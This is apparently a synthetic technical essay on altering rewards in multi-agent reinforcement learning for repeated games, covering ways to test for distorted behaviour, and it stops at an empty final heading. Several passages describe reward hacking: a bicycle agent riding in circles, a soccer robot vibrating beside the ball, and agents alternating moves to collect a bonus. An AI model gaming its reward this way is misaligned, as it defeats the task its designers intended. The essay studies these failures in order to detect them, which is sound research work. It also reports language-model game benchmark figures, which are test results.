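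Randomising the added reward gives an agent a reason to respond to its partner's moves. Suppose that half of all pairs in the running game split their rewards equally, half are selfish, and only one agent in each pair knows which kind it is in. For the other agent, each cooperative move is worth 1 if they share rewards and -2 if they don't, so it should cooperate only if it is more than two thirds sure that they share. If the informed partner cooperates only in sharing pairs, its first move reveals which kind of pair they are in, and the uninformed agent does best to copy it. A selfish partner then has a reason to cooperate at first, so that the other agent believes they share rewards, much as in the model of Kreps and his co-authors.

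Baker trained the agents on the running game's payoffs. After each round, the episode ended with probability 0.1. The agents saw the previous moves and the round number but didn't know when the episode would end. In the tests, they played exactly ten rounds with the original rewards, and their inputs correctly indicated no sharing and no noise. He repeated each experiment ten times and reported the averages with 90% confidence intervals.

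Agents trained with RUSP learned to cooperate with each other, and did so sooner when σ_max was higher, while the selfish baseline agents defected throughout. The RUSP agents also defected more often against a constant defector than against a constant cooperator, so they had learned some reciprocity, which noise made more stable.

Baker also varied how evenly group members shared their rewards. When they split rewards almost equally and there was no noise, reciprocity never emerged. This makes sense, because each agent then knows whether it is playing with a teammate and can choose a fixed move for each case. The test for reciprocity was lenient, requiring only one more defection in ten rounds against the defector than against the cooperator. Failing it is therefore strong evidence that the agents did not reciprocate, but agents that passed may have reciprocated only weakly.

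Further tests changed what the agents knew about each other:

- When both agents received the same noisy information, they ended up defecting in every round.
- When they had equally noisy information but different errors, they cooperated, though often even with a constant defector.
- Reciprocity was much more stable when each agent had a 10% chance of being replaced by one of its older versions during training.

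RUSP produced some reputation tracking when three agents took turns playing in pairs. An agent that had only watched a constant defector play others was more likely to defect when it first met that player. Neither selfish agents nor agents trained with RUSP without the noise learned to do this. RUSP also raised group rewards in Cleanup and Harvest, but the noise made no important difference there.

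In a survival game with enough food for only two of the three agents, up to 90% of the deaths in an episode fell on a single agent. Baker took this as a sign that teams had formed, since two agents were jointly keeping the third away from the food. A designer who wanted all three to cooperate would consider it a failure.

### What Baker's ten-round test can show

The training and test games differed in length, so Baker's results are limited evidence about the ten-round game. During training, an agent in round ten still had a 90% chance of playing another round, so it had no reason to treat that round as the last. It could behave the same way in the test, where a partner who knew the length could defect in round ten and gain 2. The cooperation he observed is therefore not an equilibrium of a ten-round game whose length both players know, though it may be an equilibrium of the open-ended game.

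The results also do not establish that the agents would keep cooperating in the open-ended game with selfish rewards, because Baker tested them without training them further on those rewards alone. When σ_max is above 0, agents practically never receive perfectly accurate information during training, so the test inputs were also slightly unfamiliar. Baker mentions that agents in most of his environments did better when their inputs indicated maximum uncertainty, even though the information was accurate. Some of the cooperation may therefore depend on agents continuing to act as though their partner might share their rewards.

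A more demanding test would be to continue training with selfish rewards and exactly ten rounds. If the agents can identify the last round, cooperation should unravel. Continuing with selfish rewards and random stopping would show whether RUSP had helped the agents find a lasting equilibrium that ordinary training does not find.

### Separate agents for each reward

In *Discovering Diverse Multi-Agent Strategic Behavior via Reward Randomization*, Tang, Yu and colleagues (2021) draw a set of random reward functions and train a separate pair of agents on each. They then score every pair in the original game, choose the best one and train it further on the original rewards. This fine-tuning is necessary because behaviour learned under other rewards may not be an equilibrium of the original game.

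Tang and colleagues' main example is a stag hunt in which two players who hunt stag together get 4 each. A player who takes a hare gets 3 if the partner hunts stag and 1 if the partner also takes a hare, while a player who hunts stag alone takes a large loss. If that loss is 10, hunting stag is the better choice only when the partner does so more than 11/12 of the time (about 92%). They prove that agents with random starting policies then have at most a 16% chance of learning to hunt stag together. With a loss of 50, the limit is about 4%.

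Drawing all four payoffs at random between -1 and 1 makes success much more likely. In a quarter of the draws, stag is better whatever the partner does, and many of the other draws also lead the agents to hunt stag. Tang and colleagues prove that, with N draws, the probability that at least one pair of agents learns to hunt stag together is at least 1 - 0.6^N. This bound is over 99% for ten draws and doesn't depend on the size of the loss in the original game.

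They also tested a ten-round version with a loss of 50. The table lists the training rewards for an agent in this order: both hunt stag, it hunts hare while its partner hunts stag, it hunts stag while its partner hunts hare, and both hunt hare. The scores appear to be the sum of both agents' rewards, so the maximum is 80.

| Rewards during training | Score in the original game |
|---|---|
| 4, 3, -50, 1 (original) | 20 |
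| 4, 0, 0, 0 | 74.8 |
| 0, 0, 0, 4 | 20 |
| 0, 4, 4, 0 | -470 |
| 4, 1, 4, 0 | -453.5 |

The best pair needed no fine-tuning, because hunting stag together is already an equilibrium of the original game. The pair that scored -470 had learned to choose different moves in every round, which scored well under its own rewards but very badly under the original ones. In the ten-round running example, the method would probably select a pair whose agents cooperate and earn 20 each, but enough fine-tuning should then undo the cooperation.

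Tang and colleagues also tried the method on Agar.io, a video game in which players grow by eating smaller cells. Two agents could catch more of the fleeing cells by surrounding them together, but the larger agent could also eat the smaller one. The table shows one agent's average reward over three runs. In the aggressive version, agents lost no reward when another player ate part of them.

| Method | Standard version | Aggressive version |
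|---|---|---|
| Best of several pairs trained on the original rewards | 3.8 | 3.3 |
| Best pair trained on altered rewards | 3.8 | 6.0 |
| The same pair after fine-tuning | 4.3 | 8.9 |

In the standard version, altered rewards did better than training several pairs on the original rewards only at the fine-tuning stage. Fine-tuning also raised the agents' reward while making them cooperate slightly less often, so the altered rewards had probably caused some of their earlier cooperation. In the aggressive version, some agents with fully shared rewards learned an odder strategy, in which the smaller agent waited in a corner for its partner to eat it.

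Before fine-tuning, Tang and colleagues trained the critic for a while without changing the policy, because the critic's estimates came from the altered rewards and would have been misleading in the original game. They report that this step made fine-tuning much more stable, which fits Hao and colleagues' later finding that a critic can disrupt cooperation that agents have already learned.

A set of varied agents can also serve as training partners for a new one. Tang and colleagues trained an agent for the ten-round stag hunt this way and report that it adapted well to unfamiliar opponents. It hunted stag in an average of 9.3 rounds against a player who always did so, but also in 3.6 rounds against one who always took the hare. At 50 per round, it would lose 180 in those 3.6 rounds. The results varied widely between runs, so some of the agents may have adapted well and others hardly at all.

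Unlike Baker, Tang and colleagues had little success with a single policy that received the current rewards as an input. In Agar.io, its training was unstable and it behaved almost identically under different rewards. They attributed these problems to a weakness of algorithms that learn only from recent play, but Baker used the same algorithm, PPO. His better results might be due to his critic, which also received the true sharing weights, or to his games, most of which were simpler.

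### Later work

Research since RUSP (2020) and reward randomisation (2021) has pursued similar aims by other methods. *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (2026) looks for a way to get an agent that learns only from its own reward to sustain cooperation, resist exploitation and draw a defecting partner into cooperating. If this works, there is no shared reward to remove afterwards.

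*Avalon-M1* (2026) examines how training on a collective reward carries over to other games. At several points in training, it tested a small version of its model on games that were not part of the training. When agents could contribute to a common fund without punishment for holding back, they gave 81% of their money at step 100 but only 31% at step 150. With punishment, contributions stayed between 94% and 97%. In a stag hunt, the share choosing stag fell steadily after step 100, as the model's reasoning focused more on the safety of the guaranteed payoff.

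This doesn't contradict the prediction that cooperation can last in a stag hunt, because that prediction applies to agents that continue to learn in that game. The model was still training on its collective reward elsewhere, so its choices in the stag hunt had no effect on what it learned. But a designer who tested it only at step 100 would have judged its cooperation much more favourably than one who tested it later.

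## Testing for distorted behaviour

A distortion is behaviour that agents learn because of an alteration but that an observer could mistake for a result of the original game. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the main danger in cooperative multi-agent systems as "changing the game while appearing to accelerate learning". Agents that quickly reach high rewards look successful even when their behaviour is distorted, so a designer has to search for distortions deliberately. Distortions fall into five main kinds, and no single test detects them all.

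### Cooperation regardless of the partner

A bonus for every cooperative move, or a high prosocial weight, can make cooperation the better choice whatever the partner does. When this happens, agents cooperate as often with a constant defector as with a constant cooperator. The problem doesn't show when the agents play only each other, because two unconditional cooperators in the running game earn 20 each, the same as two tit-for-tat players.

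Language models can have this weakness before a designer adds any bonus. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, trained several open models on a repeated prisoner's dilemma and two games about dividing items. In the prisoner's dilemma, they called the moves A and B and left out the game's name so that the models couldn't recall the textbook answer. When each model maximised its own reward, payoffs in all three games fell to the level of greedy play. These greedy models could also exploit GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model that the researchers ran at low reasoning effort and found too cooperative. A designer who starts from a language model should therefore test it before and after training, to avoid blaming the bonus for a habit the model already had.

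### Dependence on the bonus

Some agents cooperate only because of the added reward, and they cooperate less once that reward stops. But an agent that is no longer learning may keep cooperating at its own expense, which can look like robust cooperation.

*Mitigating Exploitation caused by Incentivization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, a master's thesis by Chelărescu (2021), studies agents that pay each other to cooperate. Once the recipient's policy has settled, the payer can stop paying and keep the benefit. Chelărescu measures exploitation by comparing what the recipient earned by cooperating, including the payments, with what it would have earned by learning independently.

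Suppose one agent in the running game always defects and pays its partner 3 for each cooperative move. Both agents then gain 1 a round, compared with 0 under mutual defection. Over ten rounds, the partner loses 20 in the game and receives 30 in payments. If the payments stop after round six but the partner's fixed policy keeps it cooperating, it receives only 18 and finishes at -2. It would have earned 0 by defecting throughout, so the measure of exploitation is 2. With no payments at all, the measure is 20.

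Chelărescu also let agents refuse payments in a game where an agent has to pull a lever and take a small penalty before others can leave through a door and collect a reward of 10. Refusal prevented exploitation but usually ended cooperation too.

### Collecting the added reward instead of pursuing the task

If agents can earn an added reward repeatedly, they may loop to collect it. In the classic case, Randløv and Alstrøm trained a simulated bicycle to balance and then ride to a goal (*Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, 1998). Their first experiments rewarded it for driving towards the goal but did not penalise it for driving away. In a passage that Klassen quotes, they report that it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

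In Klassen's example, a rider loses 1 for each step along a line and earns 100 for the last step, which reaches the goal. If the designer adds 3 for each earlier step toward the goal, a step forward earns 2 and a step back loses 1, so the round trip earns 1. Without discounting or a time limit, the rider can always earn more by making another round trip before it finishes. If the 3 comes from a potential, the rider loses it again on the step back, and the round trip earns a total of -2, as it did originally.

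Forbes and colleagues list similar cases. A soccer robot rewarded for touching the ball learned to stand beside it and vibrate. An agent rewarded for reaching places where it could not predict what would happen next got stuck watching a screen of random images.

The same thing can happen in a repeated game. Suppose a designer wants agents in the running game to forgive, and adds 3 to each agent's reward whenever both cooperate straight after a round of mutual defection. The agents can then defect in every odd round and cooperate in every even one. Each receives 5 × (2 + 3) = 25 in training, more than the 20 from steady cooperation, but the same play earns only 10 under the original payoffs. This pattern can be a subgame-perfect equilibrium of the training game, because a player who defects in an even round gets 4 instead of 5. The signs of such a loop are a short sequence that keeps repeating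 and a training reward that rises while the original score stays flat or falls.

### Passivity in a student wargame

Penalties can make agents too cautious. Suppose a win is worth 1, a loss −1 and a timeout 0. Attacking is then worthwhile for a side that wins more than 50% of its attacks. If a loss is worth −2 instead, the side has to win more than two thirds of them. Keeping the loss at −1 but subtracting 0.2 for each attack raises the threshold from 50% to 60%. Two evenly matched sides would each win only half the time, so under either change both do better by letting time run out.

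Wang and Soatto encountered this problem in MiniHedgemony, a Stanford course project that simplified a wargame developed by the research organisation RAND for defence planners. In each of 20 turns, an attacking and a defending side simultaneously decide how to use limited resources. Each side sees only a 23-number summary of the game's state, so its policy needs a memory of earlier turns.

Wang and Soatto first trained each side for 150 million steps against a scripted opponent, so that two beginners moving at random would not reinforce each other's bad habits. They then ran a league in which one side at a time learned against saved copies of the other. The program added new copies at fixed intervals. To measure progress, they had every copy of one side play every copy of the other and recorded wins, games that ran out of time, and Elo ratings, which estimate playing strength from results.

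Under the game's own scoring, later copies consistently beat earlier ones over roughly 50 generations. The attackers' rating rose from below 300 to nearly 1,600, and the defenders' from about 1,000 to nearly 2,000. Attackers improved about 1.8 times as fast for the same amount of training, so Wang and Soatto gave the defenders twice as many steps.

Wang and Soatto also tried two altered rewards, one that penalised bad outcomes more heavily and one that penalised actions. Both led to more timeouts and to the passive play described earlier. They suggest that the game already rewarded caution and that the penalties added a second incentive for it.

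That explanation fits the simple calculation above, but the project does not establish it. Wang and Soatto planned to compare styles of play only between rewards under which later copies reliably beat earlier ones. The runs with altered rewards never became that stable, so they could not make the comparison. They describe the timeout rates in these runs as high but give no figures. Training was also fragile for other reasons. One earlier version improved, collapsed and partly recovered, and Wang and Soatto stabilised it by limiting how far the policy could move from a saved copy. Unstable learning may therefore account for part of the failure. Repeating the runs with smaller penalties would help separate the two explanations.

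### A different choice among equilibria

Altering the reward can also change which of the original game's equilibria the agents reach. Perera and colleagues' bonus did this for households that were already patient enough for turn-taking to be an equilibrium. Such agents have no reason to change their behaviour when the bonus ends, so it looks as if the bonus never influenced them.

Distorted behaviour shows up as a change in how often each outcome occurs across many runs, so a single run can't reveal it. Even a few successful runs with an added reward are weak evidence that the reward changed the agents' behaviour. Devlin and Kudenko's agents coordinated 72% of the time without any shaping. At that rate, five independent runs would all succeed by chance about 19% of the time, and ten about 4% of the time.

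A bonus that leads agents to take turns counts as a distortion only if the designer draws the wrong conclusion from the result. The bonus has worked if the aim was to build agents that take turns. But the result can't show whether self-interested learners would discover turn-taking on their own, because the bonus caused it.

### Scoring with the original rewards

The designer should first freeze the trained agents and score each one's play separately, using the original payoffs. Training rewards can be misleading because they include any added bonus, which made up about half of the total for Garcia Segura and colleagues' altered agent.

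The comparison also needs agents trained on the unaltered rewards for the same time and with the same settings. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) uses a similar design to study language models in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma. It keeps the payoffs fixed, varies the wording of the instructions, the description of the model's persona and the format of its memory, and runs 30 simulations for each condition. A designer testing altered rewards would instead vary only the reward.

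Scores can also depend on how the program handles errors. In that study, the program counted an answer as defection if it still could not read a valid move after one retry. A model that often broke the required format would look less cooperative than it was, so the designer should count invalid answers separately. In contests, the designer should also count timeouts, because an average score near 0 could come from balanced fights or from no fights at all.

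A good original score does not show why the agents behaved well. Tit-for-tat players and unconditional cooperators each earn 20 when paired with their own kind, so the designer has to change the partner to tell them apart.

### Fixed partners and a new opponent

Testing the agents with fixed partners shows the difference. The table gives each agent's expected score over ten rounds of the running game, under the original payoffs. For the last row, the designer freezes the agent and trains a new opponent that sees the round number and maximises only its own score under those payoffs.

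| Partner | Unconditional cooperator | Tit-for-tat | Constant defector |
|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of itself | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Always cooperates | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Always defects | -20 | -2 | 0 |
| Moves at random | 0 | 9 | 20 |
| New opponent trained against it | -20 | 16 | 0 |

The unconditional cooperator and tit-for-tat get the same score in the first two rows, but their scores differ by 18 points against a constant defector. Baker used fixed partners in this way to look for reciprocity.

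A higher score doesn't always mean better behaviour. Against a random partner, a constant defector outscores tit-for-tat because the partner's moves don't depend on the agent's. The random partner is still useful because it cooperates and defects often enough for the designer to measure how often the agent cooperates after each kind of move. The designer can then subtract the agent's cooperation rate after defection from its rate after cooperation. From round two onward, the difference is 100 percentage points for tit-for-tat and 0 for an agent that always cooperates or always defects.

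A poor score against a constant defector can also come from forgiveness. An agent that answers a defection by defecting for two rounds and then cooperating again would cooperate in rounds one, four, seven and ten, and score -8. This is well below tit-for-tat's -2, even though the agent reciprocates, so the designer should look at the sequence of moves as well as the total.

*The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) tests language models over ten rounds against constant cooperators, constant defectors, tit-for-tat and random partners. It also pairs models with identical settings. It applies a statistical correction because some differences would appear by chance across so many comparisons. A designer who tests several bonus sizes against several partners also needs a correction for multiple comparisons.

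A short test may miss behaviour that begins only after an agent works out what its partner is doing. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) studies a language model that plays for 30 rounds and is told only that the game will probably continue. In one game against a partner that always cooperated, the model became confident of its partner's strategy while reasoning about its move in round 14, and its probability of defecting then rose sharply. This is a single example, but it is a reason to run some tests for longer than the original game.

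In larger games, no single move counts as cooperating or defecting, so the designer has to train the fixed partners. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, do this by running self-play twice. Agents that maximise their own reward supply the defecting policy, and agents that maximise the sum of both rewards supply the cooperative one. They then combine the two policies into a reciprocating agent, which estimates how much its partner gains by departing from the cooperative policy. Once that gain is large enough, the agent defects for as long as it takes to make the departure unprofitable. In the running game, a lone defection gains 2 and each round of mutual defection lowers the partner's reward by 2, so two rounds of punishment make defecting unprofitable.

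Testing an agent against fixed partners shows only how it responds to those partners. An agent may handle constant defection well and still lose to an opponent that cooperates for six rounds and then defects. Training a new opponent against the frozen agent searches more broadly for such weaknesses.

Piche and colleagues used this test on agents they had trained with Advantage Alignment, a method that adds a term to the usual training update. The term is based on how much better or worse than expected each agent's moves turned out. It favours moves that also benefit the opponent if the agent has recently done well, and moves that harm the opponent if the agent has done badly. When the researchers froze such an agent and trained a selfish learner against it, the learner did not exploit the agent and moved towards cooperation.

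The test is also worth running on methods that leave the rewards unchanged. In *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, an agent never sees its partner's reward. It estimates the partner's value by swapping the two roles in its own value estimates, then adds a multiple of the result to its own value. If the estimates are accurate and the multiple is above 0.5, cooperating in the running game has the higher combined value even against a partner that always defects. The agent's cooperative policy alone would then be as easy to exploit as a policy trained with a large prosocial weight. To guard against exploitation, the agent also learns an adversarial policy and switches between the two. When the researchers froze the full agent, ordinary learners that would otherwise have defected learned to cooperate with it.

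If the new opponent fails to exploit the agent, the opponent may simply be a weak learner. The designer can check by training the same learner against scripted players. In the running example, it should earn 40 against an unconditional cooperator and 22 against tit-for-tat. An opponent that knows which round is last can gain 2 by defecting in that round against any agent that still cooperates, so a gain of 2 is not by itself evidence of a distortion.

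### Removing the added reward and varying its size

Continuing to train the agents on the original rewards tests whether they depend on the bonus. As when the bonus is phased out, cooperation in the ten-round game should eventually disappear. The cooperation rate for each round shows whether cooperation starts breaking down in the last round and spreads to earlier ones, or breaks down in all rounds.

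This test cannot detect whether the bonus changed which equilibrium the agents reached. If the behaviour collapses, that doesn't prove it depended on the bonus either, since Hao and colleagues' agents sometimes stopped cooperating even when cooperation was an equilibrium. Training other agents only on the original rewards provides a partial check. If they reach the same behaviour as often, the bonus probably did not determine the outcome.

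The designer can also train separate agents with bonuses of different sizes. In the running game, useful sizes for a bonus on every cooperative move are 0, 1, 1.5, 2.5 and 3. In theory, agents should defect at the first three and cooperate at the last two. If agents that see the round number still cooperate at a bonus of 1, training may be unfinished or the reward code may contain a mistake. If they defect at 3, the problem is in the learner.

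The weights chosen for a test determine what it can find. *Calibrating Artificial Guilt* (2026) describes a 20-round game in which two agents take turns choosing between a safe and a risky option that affect them both. It compares weights of 0, 0.5, 1 and 1.118 on an added guilt term, the last of them fitted to human data. The weight of 0 provides a selfish baseline, which lets researchers see whether guilt has any effect. But if behaviour changed at a weight of 1/3, as it can in the running game, the three positive weights might all produce the same behaviour, leaving the exact threshold unknown.

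Forbes and colleagues describe a common use of this kind of test, in which designers shrink an added reward until the unwanted behaviour disappears. They warn that shrinking the reward may also remove its benefit and does not in general preserve the optimal policy. In a game, a smaller bonus can stop a visible loop of behaviour but still affect which equilibrium the agents reach.

### Partners from other runs and the last rounds

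Agents that train together can come to rely on a shared habit. To check for this, the designer can save agents from several runs and pair each with agents from other runs. In Perera and colleagues' simplified energy market, with an inconvenience cost of 0.5, households that take turns using the preferred slot pay 0.75 each on average. If two households from separate runs have both learned to use that slot on odd days and avoid it on even days, they will each pay 1 on odd days and 2.5 on even days. Their average cost of 1.75 is worse than the 1 they would each pay if both always used the preferred slot.

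Agents trained on the original rewards can also adopt incompatible habits, so failure with partners from other runs does not show that the bonus caused the problem. To check, the designer needs to mix partners from unaltered runs in the same way and compare the drops in performance. A good result is also limited evidence, since agents from every run with the same bonus may have learned the same habit. For example, unconditional cooperators from different runs would pass easily.

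The last rounds should be examined separately, because an average over the whole game can hide what happens in them. Agents that cooperate for nine rounds and defect in the tenth have a cooperation rate of 90%, and so do agents that defect once at a random point in each game. A plot of cooperation by round distinguishes the two. If two agents know that round ten is the last and both still cooperate in it, their behaviour is not an equilibrium of the original game.

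That plot still doesn't distinguish tit-for-tat players from unconditional cooperators, because both cooperate in round ten with their own kind. To tell them apart, the designer can force one agent to defect in round nine and watch its partner's next move. Of the two, only the tit-for-tat player will defect in round ten. An agent that always defects in round ten would also defect after the forced move, so the designer should repeat the test earlier, for example in round four. The designer can also change the length of the game. An agent that defects in round ten of a 20-round game has learned to defect in that round rather than at the end of the game.

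## Justifying and reporting the design

A designer who alters the rewards has to explain why the results still answer the original question, or which other question they answer. Designers commonly alter rewards for four reasons, each of which needs its own evidence and supports a different conclusion.

| Reason for the alteration | Evidence it needs | What the designer may conclude |
|---|---|---|
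| It leaves the equilibria unchanged | A proof that covers the repeated game, and a check that the code matches it | Behaviour that is stable in training is also an equilibrium of the original game |
| It is a training aid, and the designer judges the agents without it | Scores after further training on the original rewards | The original game can sustain this behaviour |
| It models preferences that real agents have | A measurement of those preferences, and a test on separate data | How agents with those preferences learn to play |
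| It represents an incentive that someone could impose | Someone able to observe the behaviour and enforce the incentive | How agents respond to that incentive |

### Unchanged equilibria

Lu and colleagues' theorem covers potential-based shaping in repeated games, but some invariance results cover only a single round. Garrido-Merchán, for example, considers a one-round game where all agents share the same reward. Designers often subtract from each agent's reward what the group would have earned if that agent had taken some default action, which gives the agent a clearer signal of its own contribution. The agent's move can't affect the subtracted amount, so the pure equilibria stay the same.

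The same reasoning works for one round of the running game but fails when the game repeats. Suppose the designer subtracts 4 from each agent's reward whenever its partner cooperates. An agent then receives -2 for cooperating and 0 for defecting, whatever its partner does, so defecting is still better by 2. But in an open-ended game, an agent's move can influence what its partner does later. Mutual cooperation now earns each agent -2 a round and mutual defection earns 0, so no threat of retaliation can sustain cooperation. The subtraction has therefore removed the cooperative equilibrium that exists in the original game whenever the continuation probability is at least 0.5.

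Even with a valid proof, the alteration may determine which equilibrium the agents reach, as Devlin and Kudenko's potentials did. The designer can therefore report how often each outcome occurred with and without the alteration. These frequencies matter less if the question is only whether learners can reach a certain equilibrium at all.

### A training aid

When the designer judges agents without the training aid, they may still behave as it taught them only because they haven't yet unlearned it. The designer can settle this by training them further on the original rewards. Further training can't show that the agents would have found the behaviour unaided, so a designer who claims this also needs runs without the aid. Bansal and colleagues didn't need to make that claim, because they wanted skilled wrestlers and it didn't matter how the wrestlers had learned to stand.

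This reason can't justify cooperation in the running game, because agents that know which round is last should return to defection once the aid is gone. A designer who still wants them to cooperate might argue that real players don't behave as backward induction predicts.

### How people play games of known length

People cooperate in prisoner's dilemmas of known length. Ismail (2023), in *Optimin achieves super-Nash performance*, summarises experimental findings that people cooperate more at the start of longer games and less as a game goes on. Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, combined a meta-analysis of earlier experiments with a new experiment. They found that the game's parameters significantly affect initial cooperation, whereas backward induction predicts defection from the first round whatever the parameters.

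People can keep cooperating even after long practice. In *Resilient cooperators stabilize long-run cooperation in the finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Mao, Dworkin and colleagues (2017) had 94 people play up to 400 ten-round games over twenty weekdays. For several days the first defection typically came earlier and earlier, but its timing stabilized after about a week. About 40% of the players were "resilient cooperators", who avoided this unravelling even when doing so significantly reduced their own payoffs. Using a standard learning model, Mao and colleagues predict that a large enough minority of such players can stop the unravelling permanently, even if the majority are rational.

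In the earlier example of mixed partners, a minority of tit-for-tat players is enough to make defecting from the start a poor plan, even for a player who cares only about its own score. If 40% of partners in the running game play tit-for-tat and the rest always defect, such a player averages 7.6 by playing tit-for-tat for nine rounds and then defecting, but only 1.6 by always defecting.

Kreps and his co-authors explained cooperation by players' uncertainty about their partners. *Evolutionary games on graphs*, a review, notes that adding this uncertainty produces a different game. A designer who adds tit-for-tat partners to the training should therefore report this as a change to the game, even though the payoffs stay the same.

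Ismail offers another explanation, in which players choose strategies by the payoff they can still count on if the other player makes a profitable switch. In the running game, the only profitable deterministic switch against tit-for-tat is to defect in round ten. That leaves the tit-for-tat player with 16, far more than the 0 from mutual defection. Near the end of the game, fewer cooperative rounds remain to count on, which fits the decline in cooperation.

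### Language models over ten rounds

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models on 38 games. Most games lasted ten rounds, and the instructions stated the number of rounds. Neutral letters stood for the moves and changed between games. The table shows how often some of the models cooperated in the last two rounds.

| Model | Round 9 | Round 10 |
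|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 58.9% | 58.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 64.8% | 56.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60.9% | 32.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 47.1% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 54.1% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30.4% | 0% |

Affonso puts the usual last-round cooperation rate for people at 10–20%. Gemini 3 Pro's drop in cooperation in round ten resembles the behaviour of a selfish player in the Kreps et al. model, who cooperates until a good reputation is no longer useful. Affonso suggests that the Claude models with high last-round rates may value cooperation for its own sake, or may not be inclined to apply backward induction.

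The percentages pool ten cooperation games, only four of which are prisoner's dilemmas. The others include a game about whether to visit a crowded bar, which has no pure equilibrium, so a prediction of zero cooperation doesn't apply to every game. All the models in the table except GPT-5 Nano played only against fixed strategies, with one trial for each combination of game and opponent.

The choice of opponents also affects the rates. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8% of the time when its opponent had just cooperated and 4.5% of the time when its opponent had just defected. A rate of 57% may therefore largely reflect how many of its opponents had just defected. The change in the rate from round nine to round ten is more informative than the rate itself, and this model's rate hardly changed.

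These habits also change quickly from one model generation to the next. Cooperation across all rounds fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, and rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% for Gemini 3 Flash. A preference term fitted to one model may therefore be wrong for its successor.

### Is constant defection the right prediction?

Game theory predicts constant defection when players know which round is last, care only about their own payoffs, and are sure that the other player does too. This is the right benchmark for reinforcement learners that train on the original rewards and can see the round number. It often fails to predict what people or language models will do, and which change to the game would model them depends on why it fails.

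Players sometimes don't know how long the game will last. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) corrects its earlier version, which had compared language models' cooperation with the equilibrium of a game of known length. The models had played fifteen rounds and seen the current round number, but the instructions never specified when the game would end. The models cooperated in 89–95% of valid responses, which can be equilibrium behaviour if they expect the game to go on for long enough.

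Players may also make mistakes. Guo (2023), in *GPT in Game Theory Experiments*, had copies of GPT-4 play a five-round prisoner's dilemma whose payoffs are those of the running game multiplied by 50, plus 100. He told each copy to act like a person who was either selfish or concerned with fairness. In the first four rounds, the reasons they gave for cooperating nearly always involved reputation, and involved altruism less than 20% of the time. Some of the cooperation in the last round came from errors, such as the belief that defecting could provoke the other player to defect in that same round. Fitting a guilt term to these choices would mean treating such errors as a preference.

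Other players may have habits that they can't switch off for a single round. *New Approaches to Strategic Thinking in Dynamic Games* (2026) proposes an alternative to Nash equilibrium for this case. Each player follows permanent retaliation with a single probability that applies in every round, so it can't become less cooperative in round ten without also becoming less cooperative in the others. Over H rounds, full cooperation holds if

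(H - 1)(R - P) ≥ 2(T - R).

The factor of 2 comes from assuming that a lapse is equally likely in any round, so that on average (H - 1)/2 rounds of punishment follow it. In the running game, a lapse gains 2 and loses 2 in each later round. With 4.5 later rounds on average, the expected loss is 9, and full cooperation holds in any game of at least three rounds. The assumption could describe a player with fixed habits, but not a learner that sees the round number and can adjust its behaviour in round ten separately.

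Each explanation therefore calls for a different model. A designer could represent doubts about the partner with a mixed population, errors with random moves, and real concern for others with a prosocial or guilt term. Human cooperation doesn't by itself justify adding any one of them.

### A guilt term from human data

*Calibrating Artificial Guilt*, by Mehta and Shah, tries to measure the preference directly. They used public data from 40 participants who lay in a brain scanner and chose between a safe payment and a lottery with even odds, sometimes for themselves alone and sometimes also for a partner. Every few choices, the participants rated their happiness from 0 to 100.

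Mehta and Shah estimated how much a person's happiness fell after a bad outcome for their partner. They took the weight of guilt to be the extra drop when the person, rather than the partner, had made the choice. Although the title calls the result "neurally grounded", they used only the choices and happiness ratings and didn't re-analyse the brain images.

The estimate was 1.118, with a standard error of 7.39. A 95% confidence interval would run from about -13 to 16, so the data are compatible with no guilt or with more than ten times the estimate. Mehta and Shah acknowledge that the result is not statistically significant (p = 0.44) and treat the number as a starting assumption.

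They then trained pairs of agents on similar lotteries. An agent that took a risk received a penalty equal to the weight times the amount by which its partner's payoff fell short of the lottery's average. The table shows how often the agents chose the safe option.

| Weight on guilt | Safe choices |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10.1% |
| 0.5 | 15.0% |
| 1 | 39.8% |
| 1.118 | 45.9% |
| People choosing for themselves and a partner | 48.4% |

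The fitted weight came closest to the human rate, but this is weak evidence for the calibration. Safe choices rose with the weight, so some weight was likely to match people whether or not guilt explained their choices. The target rate also came from the same dataset as the weight. Each condition used only one random seed, so it isn't clear that the gap between 39.8% and 45.9% would appear again if the experiment were repeated. People may also choose the safe option because they dislike risking their own money, and Mehta and Shah didn't compare the agents with people choosing only for themselves.

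A more basic problem is that the units don't match. The human weight is in points of happiness per bad outcome, but in the agents' reward it multiplies a shortfall in payoff, and the data don't show how many points of happiness equal one point of payoff. If people had rated their happiness from 0 to 10, the same feelings would have given a weight of about 0.11, and the agents would probably have behaved almost selfishly.

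The term matters more in a dilemma than in the lottery, where agents took turns deciding and had no reason to respond to each other's earlier choices. Suppose a defector in the running game pays a penalty of w times the amount by which its partner falls short of 2, the payoff for mutual cooperation. Against a cooperator, defecting then earns 4 - 4w and cooperating earns 2, so cooperating is better when w is above 0.5. Against another defector, defecting earns -2w and cooperating earns -2, so when w is above 1 the agent should cooperate even with a partner who always defects. The confidence interval for w includes values that produce selfish agents, reciprocating agents and agents that anyone can exploit.

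To calibrate the weight convincingly, a designer would estimate it from people playing a dilemma for payoffs, then use it to predict the choices of other people in a different dilemma. The designer would also train agents with weights across the plausible range. If the agents' behaviour changed within that range, the data would not support a single prediction.

### An incentive that someone could impose

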